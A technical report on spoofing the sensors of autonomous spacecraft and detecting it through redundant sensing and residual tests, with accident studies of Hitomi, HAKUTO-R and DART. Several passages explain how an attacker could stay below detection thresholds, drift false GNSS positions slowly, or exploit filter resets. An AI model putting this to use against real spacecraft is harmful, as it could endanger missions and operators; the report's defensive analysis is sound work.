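# Sensor Spoofing Against Autonomous Spacecraft and Its Detection by Redundant Sensing

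## How an autonomous spacecraft uses sensor readings, and how they can be falsified

Sensor spoofing means making a sensor, or the data stream attributed to it, report a false value that looks valid. Autonomous spacecraft are unusually exposed to it because onboard software reads the instruments, works out where the craft is and which way it points, and fires thrusters or spins reaction wheels accordingly, often before any person could check the result. An attacker who falsifies the readings can therefore steer the spacecraft without sending it a command. Jamming is a cruder attack that drowns the signal in noise, so the sensor reports nothing usable and leaves a gap in the data instead of a plausible value.

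Most of the defences predate concern about attackers. Sensors drift, break and are blinded by glare, so engineers fit spares and write software that compares readings with one another and with a prediction. This is part of fault management, also called fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), the onboard software that detects a fault, finds its source and responds. A common response to a serious problem is to enter safe mode, a minimal operating configuration. The same spares and software can expose a falsified reading, within limits that depend on which sensors the attacker controls and how patient the attacker is.

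### The sensors

Some sensors measure the spacecraft's position, and others measure its attitude, which is its orientation in space. Position and attitude together make up its pose. When the spacecraft is near another one, "pose" usually means its pose relative to that craft.

A gyroscope measures how fast the craft is turning. A star tracker is a camera that computes attitude by matching stars to a catalogue, several times a second. A sun sensor measures the direction of the Sun, and a magnetometer measures the local magnetic field, which software can compare with a model of the Earth's field to get attitude about two axes. In low orbit, most craft get their position from a receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, which times signals from at least four navigation satellites. A camera can measure the direction to another spacecraft or to a landmark.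 Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, and an altimeter measures height above the ground, usually with radar or laser pulses.

These instruments differ widely in precision. The guidance chapter of NASA's *State-of-the-Art of Small Spacecraft Technology* (2026) puts the best star trackers for small satellites at about 8 arcseconds, sun sensors at 0.1 degrees and GPS receivers at 1.5 metres. Those figures come largely from manufacturers, and NASA has not verified them. The chapter also lists ordinary reasons a working sensor can give a wrong reading: sunlight reflected off the Earth can skew a sun sensor's measurement, and a magnetometer cannot distinguish the Earth's field from that of a motor a few centimetres away.

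### From a reading to a turning wheel

A satellite that has to hold its camera on one point in the sky measures its attitude with a star tracker a few times a second and uses a gyroscope to track its rotation between those readings. Both sensors feed the state estimator, the software that combines sensor readings and a motion model into one estimate of position, velocity and attitude. The estimator is usually a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the attitude at the next moment and how uncertain that prediction is. When a star-tracker reading arrives, the filter computes the residual (the difference between the reading and its predicted value) and moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading. The fraction it moves is called the gain, which is large when the prediction is uncertain and the sensor is precise.

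For example, if the target and prediction for a single axis are both 10.00 degrees and the star tracker reports 10.10, the residual is 0.10. With a gain of 0.3, the new estimate is 10.03. The controller turns the gap between estimate and target into a command, in this case to reduce the angle by 0.03 degrees. A motor then speeds up a reaction wheel, a flywheel inside the craft, and the craft rotates in the opposite direction. Thrusters can also turn the craft by expelling propellant, and they can change its orbit.

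Suppose the craft's true attitude was 10.00 and the extra 0.10 was false. The loop repeats, making a smaller correction each time, until the star tracker reports 10.00. The true attitude is then 9.90, and all the numbers in the loop agree. The gyroscope doesn't reveal the error because it measured a real turn that matched the command. The falsification appeared in the residual when it began, then faded as the craft turned in response.

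Flight systems split this work among several filters. *Extended Kalman Filter Performance on the Artemis-1 Mission* (Sullivan and D'Souza, 2023) describes four aboard Orion, the capsule NASA flew uncrewed beyond Earth orbit in 2022. One estimates position, velocity and attitude together during ascent and entry. In space, two others estimate position and velocity, one near the Earth and one farther out, while a fourth estimates attitude. An extended Kalman filter approximates curved relationships by straight lines around its current estimate, which will matter for the residual test.

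Several steps in this chain now use learned components, such as neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of writing out as rules. Their most established use is processing camera images. Seeker, a small satellite of 2019, used a neural network to turn pictures from an industrial camera into a bearing to another spacecraft, while a laser rangefinder measured the distance. Because the two instruments provided different information, they complemented each other more than they checked each other. NASA reports that thruster failures kept Seeker from completing its manoeuvres, though many of its core technologies worked.

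Learned software also monitors spacecraft for faults. *AI cybersecurity* (Kaczmarek, 2025), a general overview by an author from the space industry, lists autonomous fault detection and recovery among the uses of AI aboard satellites, along with docking and navigation. If a fault-detection network misses a false reading, that reading passes to the components that steer the spacecraft. Some learned controllers turn sensor readings directly into commands, and researchers have tested these in orbit.

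### Four entry points

The easiest attack may be to falsify what a spacecraft's sensors receive, without tampering with the spacecraft itself. A GNSS receiver computes a position from whatever radio signals it accepts as coming from navigation satellites, so a transmitter that imitates these signals can shift the computed position even though the receiver is working correctly.

An attacker can also use light, a magnetic field or radio energy to disturb the sensing element or its wiring, so that the value is already wrong when the electronics turn it into a number. Cyr, Long and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position Paper* that this risk is growing because private companies and even hobbyists build small satellites from commercial off-the-shelf parts, including the chips that measure rotation and acceleration. They warn that such spoofing could end in "mission-catastrophic kinetic actions",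 meaning that the spacecraft makes movements that ruin its mission. The paper argues for what threat models should include and does not document attacks on satellites.

An attacker who compromises a component or the data bus, the shared wiring over which onboard units exchange messages, can falsify readings without physically deceiving a sensor. A unit supplied with hidden malicious code can send any value over the bus, and so can another device that imitates the unit. *Silent Subversion* (2026) examines this supply-chain route, and its proposed defences include a monitoring application that flags abnormal message rates or unusual subscriptions to data. Because such a monitor checks patterns of message traffic, it is unlikely to flag a false value sent by the normal unit at the normal rate.

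Altering images is a separate case because the attacker targets how the data is interpreted. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a neural network give a wrong answer, and it can be too slight for a person to notice. The attacker can change the image file or the scene in front of the camera. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (Thummala, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of changing the scene, in which someone repaints the markings on a ship to mislead a rocket that uses them to land. Attackers do not need a copy of the network they are attacking, because a change computed on a substitute network will often fool the original as well.

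SPARTA's *Spoofing* (2022), an entry in the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attack techniques against spacecraft, classifies spoofing by route instead: electrical, optical, magnetic, or through crafted data packets. It includes blinding a star tracker. In this report, that is jamming, and the distinction matters because a missing reading triggers quite different software from a wrong one.

The attack's entry point also determines how much cryptography can help. Authenticating messages between units on the bus makes it much harder for a device to impersonate one of them, and SPARTA strongly recommends authentication inside the spacecraft as well as on its radio links. But a signature only establishes which unit sent a reading, not whether the reading is true. A spoofed GNSS receiver will sign its false position, and a star tracker running malicious code will sign its false readings too.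 The spacecraft therefore also has to check whether the values are plausible.

### Why an attack is harder to catch than a fault

Faults have physical causes, such as radiation flipping a bit, a bearing wearing, or the Sun entering a sensor's field of view. The resulting errors are sometimes subtle, but only by chance, whereas an attacker can design errors to evade the software's checks. The software flags or discards a reading when its residual exceeds a threshold, and an attacker who knows that threshold can aim just below it. An attack that keeps every residual below its threshold is called a stealthy attack, and there are proofs that for some sets of captured sensors, no test on the readings can reveal one.

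Spare sensors protect less well against a deliberate attack than against independent failures. Suppose each of two star trackers has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same month is one in a million, and the chance that both fail by reporting the same wrong attitude is smaller still. But an attacker who has compromised both through a shared supplier can reliably make both report the same wrong attitude. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause corrupts several supposedly independent sensors together. Such failures can also happen by accident, but an attacker deliberately looks for ways to cause them.

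Attackers may also want to set off a spacecraft's fault detection. SPARTA notes that small, consistent biases can drive a filter to an incorrect state, while sudden steps can trigger fault responses or mode switches. In *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis* (2024), Weber and Franke draw the same distinction for AI systems that analyse spacecraft telemetry, listing missed incidents and unnecessary control actions as separate risks of sensor spoofing. An attacker may only want to force the spacecraft into safe mode, where it has usually stopped doing its job. Designers therefore cannot simply tighten a detection threshold until it catches every false reading, because each tightening makes it easier for an attacker to trigger a fault response.

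*Silent Subversion* recommends that fault management corroborate an anomaly across several subsystems before doing anything disruptive. This seems right for forced alarms, but it delays the response to a real failure that only one sensor can detect.

### Limits and comparisons

The simplest check is a limit on the range of a value or on how fast it may change. Such checks can reject a reading of 400 degrees, a heavy satellite's apparent turn of 20 degrees in a quarter of a second, or a position with a timestamp a minute old. They take almost no computation and catch gross errors whatever the cause. But the limits must be loose enough to allow the fastest legitimate manoeuvre. If the limit on a star tracker is 3 degrees a second, about the fastest turn at which the more expensive models still work, a false attitude could swing through 90 degrees in half a minute without exceeding it.

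Comparing sensors is a stronger check, but what it can catch depends on the kind of redundancy. Duplicate redundancy means several sensors of the same kind measuring the same quantity. With three star trackers, software can outvote one that disagrees with the other two. With two, it can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which reading to discard, and with one, it has no duplicate to compare against. Four of the nine off-the-shelf attitude units for small satellites that NASA lists contain exactly one star tracker. Duplicates also share weaknesses. A flaw in their shared firmware affects all of them, so comparing their readings will not reveal it.

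Dissimilar redundancy means using sensors that work on different physical principles to get information about the same quantity. For example, a star tracker and a magnetometer both provide information about a spacecraft's orientation. An attacker then has to falsify both starlight and a magnetic field so that the two readings agree, or take control of two unrelated units. The sensors have no common flaw to exploit unless their readings pass through the same computer or bus before they are compared.

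Dissimilar sensors rarely measure exactly the same thing. A sun sensor gives only the direction to the Sun, which stays the same when the spacecraft rotates about that line. A false star-tracker attitude that differs from the truth by such a rotation, through any angle, therefore agrees perfectly with the sun sensor. A magnetometer can detect such a rotation unless the magnetic field lies along the same line, and the sun sensor does not work in the Earth's shadow. Sensors also differ in precision. A good sun sensor is accurate to 0.1 degrees (360 arcseconds), which is 45 times coarser than an 8-arcsecond star tracker, so disagreements smaller than 0.1 degrees cannot be told apart from ordinary noise. For a satellite looking straight down from 500 kilometres, an error of 0.1 degrees moves the point it is aimed at by nearly 900 metres on the ground.

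Cost gives designers a reason to use fewer sensors. The Remora mission, launched in December 2025 by the American companies Starfish Space and Impulse Space, achieved a fully autonomous rendezvous with what NASA described as "just a single camera system". The approaching spacecraft appears to have had no second kind of sensor to check the camera's readings of the other spacecraft's position.

### The residual test

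A prediction can stand in for a second sensor. The estimator already computes, for every reading, what the reading ought to be and how far off it might reasonably fall. The usual test statistic is the normalised innovation squared, "innovation" being another word for residual:

NIS = r′S⁻¹r

The residual r is a column of numbers, one for each component of the measurement, r′ is the same numbers written as a row, and S is the covariance that the estimator calculates for r. S adds the uncertainty of the prediction to the noise of the sensor. If the components are independent, the formula divides each component of the residual by its expected standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.

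If the readings are genuine, the noise is Gaussian and S is correct, the NIS follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the measurement has components. Engineers can use this distribution to calculate how often a given threshold will reject good data. NASA's handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025) recommends the test for a reason unrelated to attacks. A single large residual can push an extended Kalman filter outside the region where its linear approximations hold. The handbook also advises giving each type of measurement a switch with the settings "accept", "inhibit" and "force", so that operators can override the test in either direction.

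For example, a GNSS receiver reports position in three components, and the estimator expects residuals with a standard deviation of 10 metres in each. The threshold is set at 11.34 because 99% of genuine readings have an NIS below that value. A residual of 20, 10 and −10 metres gives an NIS of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the reading passes. A residual of 30, 20 and 0 metres gives 9 + 4 = 13, so the software discards the reading.

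A working sensor whose readings have not been falsified still exceeds 11.34 once in a hundred readings, which at one reading a second produces 864 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more falsification through. The figures below are calculated for this example. The last three columns give the chance that the test flags the first false reading when the falsification adds an offset of the stated size to ordinary noise.

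| Threshold | Honest readings flagged | False alarms a day | 20 m offset | 30 m offset | 50 m offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.81 | 5% | 4,320 | 36% | 71% | 99% |
| 11.34 | 1% | 864 | 16% | 48% | 97% |
| 21.11 | 0.01% | about 9 | 1% | 9% | 73% |

A threshold of 11.34 is sensible for ignoring data, because discarding one good reading in a hundred does a filter little harm. It is far too low for entering safe mode, since one good reading in a hundred would trigger it. Designers can partly avoid this dilemma by using different thresholds for different responses, or by requiring several flags in a row.

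All of this depends on an accurate S. If the estimator overstates its uncertainty, S grows, the NIS shrinks and false readings are accepted. If it understates its uncertainty, the filter starts to reject valid readings, a failure that Carpenter and D'Souza treat as common enough to need its own recovery procedure. The direction of the residual also matters. If the estimator is uncertain by 30 metres along the orbit and 5 metres in height, a 30-metre residual adds 1 to the NIS along the orbit but 36 in height, so an attacker can introduce a much larger error along the orbit without being detected.

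Detection also depends on which readings are tested together. Chidambaram, Hylbert and Silva (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques*, simulated a large satellite with a star tracker, a magnetometer and a gyroscope, and injected brief spikes into the gyroscope's readings. A single test over all eleven measured numbers missed a spike of 0.75 radians a second and reacted only when the spike reached about 1. A separate test on the gyroscope's three numbers caught the smaller spike and identified the gyroscope as the source, so the filter could continue with the other two sensors. The pooled test is less sensitive because it has to allow for the noise of every sensor at once. Even the smaller spike was large, at 43 degrees a second, roughly five times the satellite's initial turning rate. Ideally, a flight filter would detect much smaller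 spikes.

The same simulations showed that a test on single readings works poorly against persistent errors. It removed a 0.3-second spike but did poorly on a 10-second fault, which a moving average of the NIS then caught. Chidambaram and colleagues compare that average with the same chi-squared distribution as a single reading, which loses much of the test's statistical power, because the average NIS over many genuine readings varies far less than the NIS of one. In the GNSS example, the average NIS over 100 genuine readings exceeds 3.60 only 1% of the time, provided that successive residuals are independent. With the threshold at 3.60, a steady residual offset of 10 metres sets off the alarm about nine times in ten. The single-reading test, with its threshold at 11.34, flags only 3% of the same readings. Averaging delays detection, however, so the false data can act for up to 100 readings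 before the alarm.

An attacker can make detection harder by changing the falsified position more slowly. A deliberately simplified example is an estimator that moves a tenth of the way towards each accepted reading. If the falsified position drifts by 1 metre per reading, the estimate trails behind it and the residual settles at 10 metres, which the averaged test would probably catch. If it drifts by 0.1 metres per reading, the residual settles at 1 metre, and the averaged test flags it barely more often than genuine data. At one reading a second, this slower drift puts the estimate about 360 metres from the true position after an hour.

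A real orbit estimator is harder to mislead than this one because it includes a model of gravity, and many drifts do not match any possible orbit. Engineers can also compare the filter's estimate with a backup ephemeris, a prediction of the orbit that uses no new measurements. False readings cannot change this prediction once it is loaded, but it becomes less accurate over time as air drag and sunlight alter the craft's path. The backup's independence matters because, as SPARTA warns, a model that uses only the same compromised readings as the system it monitors may reproduce the attacker's false data instead of detecting it.

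## Three accidents in which a spacecraft trusted the wrong reading

Spacecraft have failed without any attacker because their software relied on a wrong value when a correct one was available. Investigators have published findings on three of these failures. The Japanese X-ray observatory Hitomi broke apart in orbit in 2016, the lunar lander HAKUTO-R Mission 1 crashed in 2023, and NASA's 2005 DART spacecraft (unrelated to the probe of the same name that hit an asteroid in 2022) ran into the satellite it was approaching. In each case, two values disagreed, and the onboard software chose between them using a rule written years earlier. A spoofed sensor would pose the same problem. The evidence comes from flight data, with simulations filling some of the gaps.

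### Hitomi: a rotation that did not exist

JAXA, Japan's space agency, launched Hitomi on 17 February 2016 to observe X-rays from black holes and galaxy clusters. The satellite had to determine its attitude to within a few arcseconds. For this it normally used gyroscopes, which measured its rotation 32 times a second, and a star tracker, which measured its attitude four times a second.

Gyroscopes have a small, fairly steady error called bias, which makes them report a slight rotation even when the craft is still. Software that tracks the craft's attitude by adding up these readings also adds up the bias, so an error of 0.01 degrees a second becomes 0.1 degrees after ten seconds. Hitomi's Kalman filter therefore estimated the bias by comparing the gyroscopes with the star tracker, and subtracted it from the gyroscope readings. On 26 March the filter's estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour,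 when the real bias was about 0.3 degrees an hour.

The table follows the reconstruction in JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016). No ground station was receiving telemetry during the decisive minutes, so JAXA inferred some steps from later data and reproduced them in simulations.

| Japanese time, 26 March | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 03:02–03:13 | Last contact with a healthy satellite | Telemetry |
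| 03:22 | Hitomi finishes turning towards a distant galaxy | Flight plan |
| 04:10 | The star tracker starts tracking, the filter resets and the bias estimate jumps | Inferred from later telemetry |
| Between 04:10 and 04:14 | The star tracker drops out and the bias estimate freezes | Inferred, reproduced in simulation |
| 04:14 | The star tracker resumes, but the software rejects its readings | Inferred from later telemetry |
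| 05:49–06:02 | The bias estimate stands at 21.7 degrees an hour and solar power is low | Telemetry |
| 09:52–10:04 | The reaction wheels are close to their limit | Telemetry |
| 10:06–10:10 | Hitomi enters a safe mode that uses thrusters | Simulation |
| About 10:37 | Hitomi breaks up | Debris orbits traced backwards |

After each turn, the software reset the filter and gave it a high gain so that it would settle quickly and save observing time. The high gain made the bias estimate swing to a large value at first, and continued star-tracker readings then brought it down. The same swing had followed earlier turns without harm. This time the star tracker stopped shortly after it started, probably because it had too few bright stars in view, and the filter kept a value from the middle of the swing.

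JAXA found very little chance that the gyroscopes had failed. The satellite was still and the gyroscopes measured almost no rotation, but the software subtracted 21.7 degrees an hour from their reading and computed a rotation in the opposite direction. It used the reaction wheels to stop this nonexistent rotation, which set the satellite turning at about 22 degrees an hour. The subtraction now gave roughly zero, so the estimator calculated that the satellite was at rest and the controller made no further correction.

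The star tracker could have corrected the drift within seconds, but the software discarded any star tracker reading that differed from the estimated attitude by more than 1 degree and carried on with the gyroscopes alone. At 21.7 degrees an hour, the estimate drifted by 1 degree in less than three minutes. The star tracker came back up to four minutes after the drift began, when the gap was already too wide. The gap kept widening, and over nearly six hours the software probably discarded tens of thousands of correct readings.

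The one-degree threshold was about 400 times the star tracker's stated accuracy of 8.8 arcseconds, so it was not too tight. JAXA gives two reasons for the rule: star trackers produce occasional noise, and a gyroscope-based estimate normally stays accurate for some time without them. Both are true, but the second holds only if the bias estimate is right, which the rule did not check. If the estimate keeps drifting, a fixed limit of any size will eventually exclude a correct sensor.

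Hitomi carried a second star tracker, but only one was in use that morning because operators had not finished adjusting the pair. The planned two-tracker configuration might not have helped. To avoid small shifts in attitude during an observation, the software was to ignore both trackers and rely on the gyroscopes if either tracker became unavailable. The second tracker would therefore have added another way to lose star-tracker data.

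### Why Hitomi's sun sensor did not settle the matter

Hitomi also had a sun sensor. In normal operation, the Sun lay within 30 degrees of the direction the solar panels faced. By the last telemetry contact it was about 123 degrees away, so even a crude measurement would have exposed the error.

The designers had decided not to use the sensor for this purpose. It measured angles properly only within a 20-degree field, which was narrower than the satellite's normal 30-degree range, so an ordinary observation with the Sun at 25 degrees might have set off a false alarm and sent the satellite into safe mode. The project team wanted to protect observing time, so the software instead used the Sun angle calculated from its own attitude estimate. That check could not catch an error in the estimate, because the calculated Sun angle stayed normal as long as the estimate showed a stationary satellite.

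A coarser test could have avoided the false alarms. According to JAXA, the designers considered a rule that would respond when the Sun went beyond 41 degrees and an automatic alarm for unused star-tracker data, but adopted neither. Operators were supposed to watch the telemetry for unused readings instead, but the project did not communicate the procedure properly.

The 41-degree rule would probably have worked in time, because the reaction wheels did not reach their limit until about six hours after the rotation began. At 22 degrees an hour, the Sun would have moved from the centre of the permitted range to 41 degrees in just under two hours. In the worst case, it would have started 30 degrees off on the far side and taken a little over three hours. The Earth's shadow could have delayed detection by roughly another half hour.

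Solar power had already fallen by 05:49, which was a second independent clue. JAXA's recommendations for later satellites include using measured sun-sensor output and generated power to detect a wrong attitude, and not letting software keep rejecting a star tracker for a long time.

A rotation of one turn in 16 hours would not have destroyed the satellite by itself. Hitomi used magnetic torquers, electromagnets that push against the Earth's field, to remove the angular momentum that built up in its wheels, but the torquers did not work properly with a wrong attitude estimate. The wheels approached their limit of 120 newton-metre-seconds, and Hitomi switched to a safe mode that did use the sun sensor and was meant to turn the satellite back towards the Sun with thrusters.

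But a support contractor had made a mistake in the thruster settings four weeks earlier. Three days before Hitomi was due to extend a long instrument boom, an operator calculated new settings and left minus signs on values that should have been positive. Nobody ran the check on the simulator, and JAXA ordered the upload once the boom was out. When safe mode began, the thrusters sped up the rotation. JAXA calculates that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees a second and the boom at 90 to 125, depending on the axis.

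### HAKUTO-R Mission 1: a correct altitude that looked like a fault

Hitomi's software rejected correct readings because its estimate had drifted. The first lander built by ispace, a Tokyo company, also rejected correct readings, but because the height of the ground beneath it had changed. The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres above the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time, and measured its altitude with a laser rangefinder.

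On its way to the landing site, the lander crossed a cliff about 3 kilometres high, which ispace (2023) identified as a crater rim. As the ground dropped away, the measured altitude rose sharply. Mehta, in the lunar exploration newsletter *Moon Monday #129*, names the crater as Atlas and notes that the rangefinder had measured the change correctly.

The measured altitude differed from the software's own estimate by more than the allowed limit, so the software classified the reading as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor's altitude data from then on. Engineers had included this rule to keep the lander stable if the sensor broke. It was a plausibility test of the kind described in the previous section, and it worked as written, but the altitude estimate it used did not account for the cliff.

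The lander completed its planned braking and descended upright at less than 1 metre a second, a suitable speed for just above the ground. But its estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 kilometres up. Covering that distance at 1 metre a second would have taken 83 minutes, and the propellant ran out well before then, so the lander fell. Ispace's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, gave an estimated impact speed of more than 100 metres a second, Courthouse News reports. A free fall from 5 kilometres in lunar gravity would end at about 127 metres a second.

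The final error was about 2 kilometres larger than the height of the cliff, and ispace's published findings do not explain the difference. Further drift after the software stopped using the rangefinder could account for part of it.

The most direct solution would have been a terrain map that included the crater rim. The software could then have predicted the sudden increase in altitude and accepted the reading. But ispace had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its landing simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. A rule that rejected jumps in altitude was much safer at the original target, which the Deccan Herald reports was Lacus Somniorum, a flat plain.

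The software could also have checked the altitude against the lander's own motion, though apparently nobody had programmed it to. If a craft descending at nearly 1 metre a second is at altitude zero, it will touch the ground within seconds and its accelerometers will register the contact. If they register nothing, the altitude is wrong, and the software could then have started using the rangefinder again. Whether this would have saved the lander depends on how much propellant it had left, since it still had 5 kilometres to descend.

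The lander's designers had good reason to prepare for a bad rangefinder. Two years later, ispace's second lander also crashed, and ispace (2025) traced that failure to rangefinder hardware that delivered valid measurements too late for the craft to slow down enough. Removing the plausibility test would have reduced the risk of a bad estimate overriding a good rangefinder, as happened on the first mission, but increased the risk from a faulty rangefinder.

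### DART: a restart from the faulty sensor

DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) used the opposite rule. If its estimated and measured positions differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the measurement, which came from a faulty sensor.

NASA launched DART on 15 April 2005 to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. The spacecraft could not receive commands, so operators could watch it go wrong but not intervene. It carried two GPS receivers and MUBLCOM carried one, which together gave the relative position and velocity of the two craft. For the final approach, DART had the Advanced Video Guidance Sensor (AVGS), which bounced laser light off targets on MUBLCOM. The AVGS was to give only the direction to the satellite until DART came within 200 metres, when it would also give distance and relative attitude.

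NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes how the approach failed. The main GPS receiver reported a velocity wrong by about 0.6 metres a second. Early in the mission, the estimated and measured positions differed enough to trigger a reset, and the software took its new starting velocity from this receiver. The estimate then drifted away from the measured position until it triggered another reset, which reintroduced the velocity error. These resets recurred about every three minutes for the rest of the mission.

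A velocity error of 0.6 metres a second produces a position error of 108 metres in three minutes if nothing corrects it. Position measurements should have kept correcting the estimate, but the team had lowered the gain shortly before launch, which gave the estimate too much weight relative to the measurements. If the simplified estimator from the previous section takes one reading a second and moves a tenth of the way towards each, the gap between its estimate and the readings settles at 6 metres. With a gain of a hundredth, the gap grows to 60 metres. DART's actual gains are not public, but NASA's investigators found that the original, higher setting would have broken the cycle of resets.

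The velocity error of 0.6 metres a second was also well within the design requirements, which allowed up to 2 metres a second, although the software could not handle that much. The team already knew about the receiver's fault but had not installed the fix. Most of the team did not know that the software used this velocity at all, and the preflight simulator modelled the receiver's velocity measurements as perfect. Scott Croomes, who chaired the investigation, told SpaceNews that the receiver's error would not have been a problem if the software had allowed for it.

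The repeated resets caused unnecessary thruster firings and used up propellant. They also kept DART from making full use of its best sensor, the AVGS. Before the AVGS could supply distance, the spacecraft had to pass through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the software never switched the sensor to its full mode, and the AVGS continued to supply only direction.

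This combination was dangerous because the AVGS helped DART aim accurately at MUBLCOM while the distance still came from the faulty navigation estimate. Direction alone cannot show distance, since a satellite straight ahead is in the same direction at 100 metres as at 10. When DART hit MUBLCOM, it was moving towards the satellite at 1.5 metres a second, but its navigation system estimated that the satellite was 130 metres away and that DART was backing away at 0.3 metres a second.

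DART had collision-avoidance software, which activated 83 seconds before the impact. But it took its distance and speed from the same navigation data as the guidance system, so it could not calculate an effective escape. The AVGS was close enough to make a range measurement that would have exposed the error, but a bad position estimate had prevented the switch to that measurement.

MUBLCOM survived the collision and returned to operation after an automatic restart. In a recommendation directly relevant to spoofing, the investigators said that spacecraft that approach others autonomously should have collision-avoidance sensors completely independent of their main navigation sensors. They also criticised the project's failure analysis because it had considered the complete loss of a navigation component but not a component that kept working badly, as a spoofed sensor would.

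### What an attacker could gain from a rejected sensor

Hitomi and the lander kept their estimates and discarded correct readings, while DART discarded its estimate and restarted from a wrong reading. It is therefore not safe for a spacecraft to always trust its estimate or always trust the reading. As with two star trackers that disagree, comparing the two values is not enough to tell which is wrong.

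This lets an attacker cause an error that lasts after the attack stops. In the GNSS example from the previous section, a slow drift moved the estimated position about 360 metres from the truth in an hour. If the false signals then end and genuine ones return, the first genuine reading differs from the estimate by about 360 metres, or 36 standard deviations. This gives a normalised innovation squared of 1,296, well above the threshold of 11.34, so the residual test rejects the genuine signals and the spacecraft continues with the position the attacker gave it.

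A well-designed Kalman filter would eventually recover, because its uncertainty grows while it rejects every reading, which loosens the test. This could take a long time in an overconfident filter. Hitomi's 1-degree limit was fixed, so waiting could not help.

Hitomi also shows that the timing of false readings matters. Right after a reset, the filter's gain is high, so a few readings can change the estimate considerably, and operators expect unusual values while the filter settles. Brief false readings at that point could do more damage than the same readings an hour later, particularly if the sensor then went silent. The result might look like an ordinary fault in the star tracker, because the software would keep rejecting its data.

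The DART accident suggests that a small false value can be enough to cause an accident. An attacker who shifted a GPS velocity by 0.6 metres a second would have stayed inside the spacecraft's own accuracy requirement. An error of that size mattered because the software restarted its estimate from the GPS velocity, then used that estimate to decide whether to switch on another sensor's distance measurements. Designers looking for weak points should therefore check which decisions depend on a reading, as well as how much error it may contain.

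None of the three accidents shows that an attacker could have inserted the false value. Hitomi's false value came from its estimator and DART's from a known fault, while the lander's rangefinder was correct throughout. The outcomes also depended on mistakes that an attacker could not have counted on. If Hitomi's thruster settings had been right, it would probably have survived in safe mode and lost only observing time, a much smaller loss that might still satisfy some attackers. DART would have received distance data if it had flown 2 metres closer to its waypoint.

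The plausibility test can also stop an attack. If an attacker had taken over the lander's rangefinder above a flat plain and added 3 kilometres to its readings, the test would have discarded the false altitude and probably protected the landing.

JAXA's advice to limit how long software rejects a sensor would help after a temporary attack or an error in the estimate. But if an attacker still controls a rejected star tracker, software that readmits it after ten minutes will accept its false readings, so the attacker only has to keep sending the same wrong attitude. When the time limit expires, the software should therefore compare the conflicting values with a third source, such as the sun sensor or the power from the solar panels, before deciding which to keep.

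Even then, the third source can detect only errors large enough for it to measure. Hitomi's Sun angle was never supposed to exceed 30 degrees, so an attitude error of 10 degrees could not have triggered the 41-degree rule. With that error, the telescope would have pointed well away from its target, and the first sign of trouble might have been an X-ray source missing from the data.

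## False satellite-navigation signals in low Earth orbit

DART's faulty velocity arose inside its own GPS receiver. To mislead a working receiver, an attacker needs only a transmitter with a line of sight to the spacecraft. GPS and Galileo satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are very faint in low orbit, and a nearer transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. Measurements published in 2026 show a great deal of interference that drowns out the signals, but there is much less evidence of successful imitation in orbit.

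### How a receiver finds its position and the time

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a repeating code with a known timing, and a message that describes its own orbit and clock. The receiver notes when the code arrives by its own clock, subtracts the time at which the code left, and multiplies the difference by the speed of light. Engineers call the result a pseudorange, because it is the distance to the satellite plus an error from the receiver's imperfect clock:

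P = |r − s| + cb

Here r is the receiver's position, s is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the amount by which the receiver's clock runs ahead. Position has three components and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs four satellites. A clock that is one microsecond fast adds 300 metres to every pseudorange, and the receiver can separate this error from a real change of position because it is the same for every satellite. The Doppler shifts of the signals give the receiver's velocity in the same way, along with its clock drift, the rate at which the clock gains or loses time.

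A receiver can compute a position from false signals only if they are consistent with one another. Clements, Ellis and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of attack in *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit*. In broadcast spoofing, a transmitter sends one set of false signals over a wide area, and the computed position or time usually jumps in every receiver that accepts them. In targeted spoofing, the attacker tracks one receiver's motion and gradually draws its computed position away from the true one. Targeted spoofing is expensive and difficult, and they consider it less common.

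### What depends on the answer

A satellite at an altitude of 500 kilometres moves at about 7.6 kilometres a second, so small errors in time matter as well as errors in position. If its clock is a tenth of a second slow, a manoeuvre programmed for a particular moment begins 760 metres too far along the orbit. Position errors also affect pointing, even with a perfect star tracker. To aim a camera or an antenna at a place on the ground, the software calculates the direction using the satellite's own position. If that position is wrong by a kilometre, the camera will point at a spot roughly a kilometre from its target.

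Collision avoidance works by comparing predicted paths, so a false position can hide a real close approach, or produce an apparent one and lead the craft to use propellant on an unnecessary manoeuvre. Pultarova (2026), in *It's quite a bit more than we expected*, reports that constellations such as SpaceX's Starlink rely on GPS for collision avoidance.

In a study for the European Space Agency, the Austrian institute Joanneum Research (2023) ranked these uses by risk. For attitude and orbit control in low orbit, it put the typical accuracy at 1 to 2 metres and the tolerable error at 10 to 20 metres.

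### Jamming measured from Pulsar-0

Pulsar-0 is an experimental satellite that the Californian company Xona Space Systems launched in 2025 to test its own navigation signal. It orbits at 500 kilometres and also carries a GPS receiver. Pultarova reports that the receiver worked well over North America but had trouble from France to the borders of Pakistan. In the worst areas, the signal strength fell from the usual 40 decibels to as little as 10.

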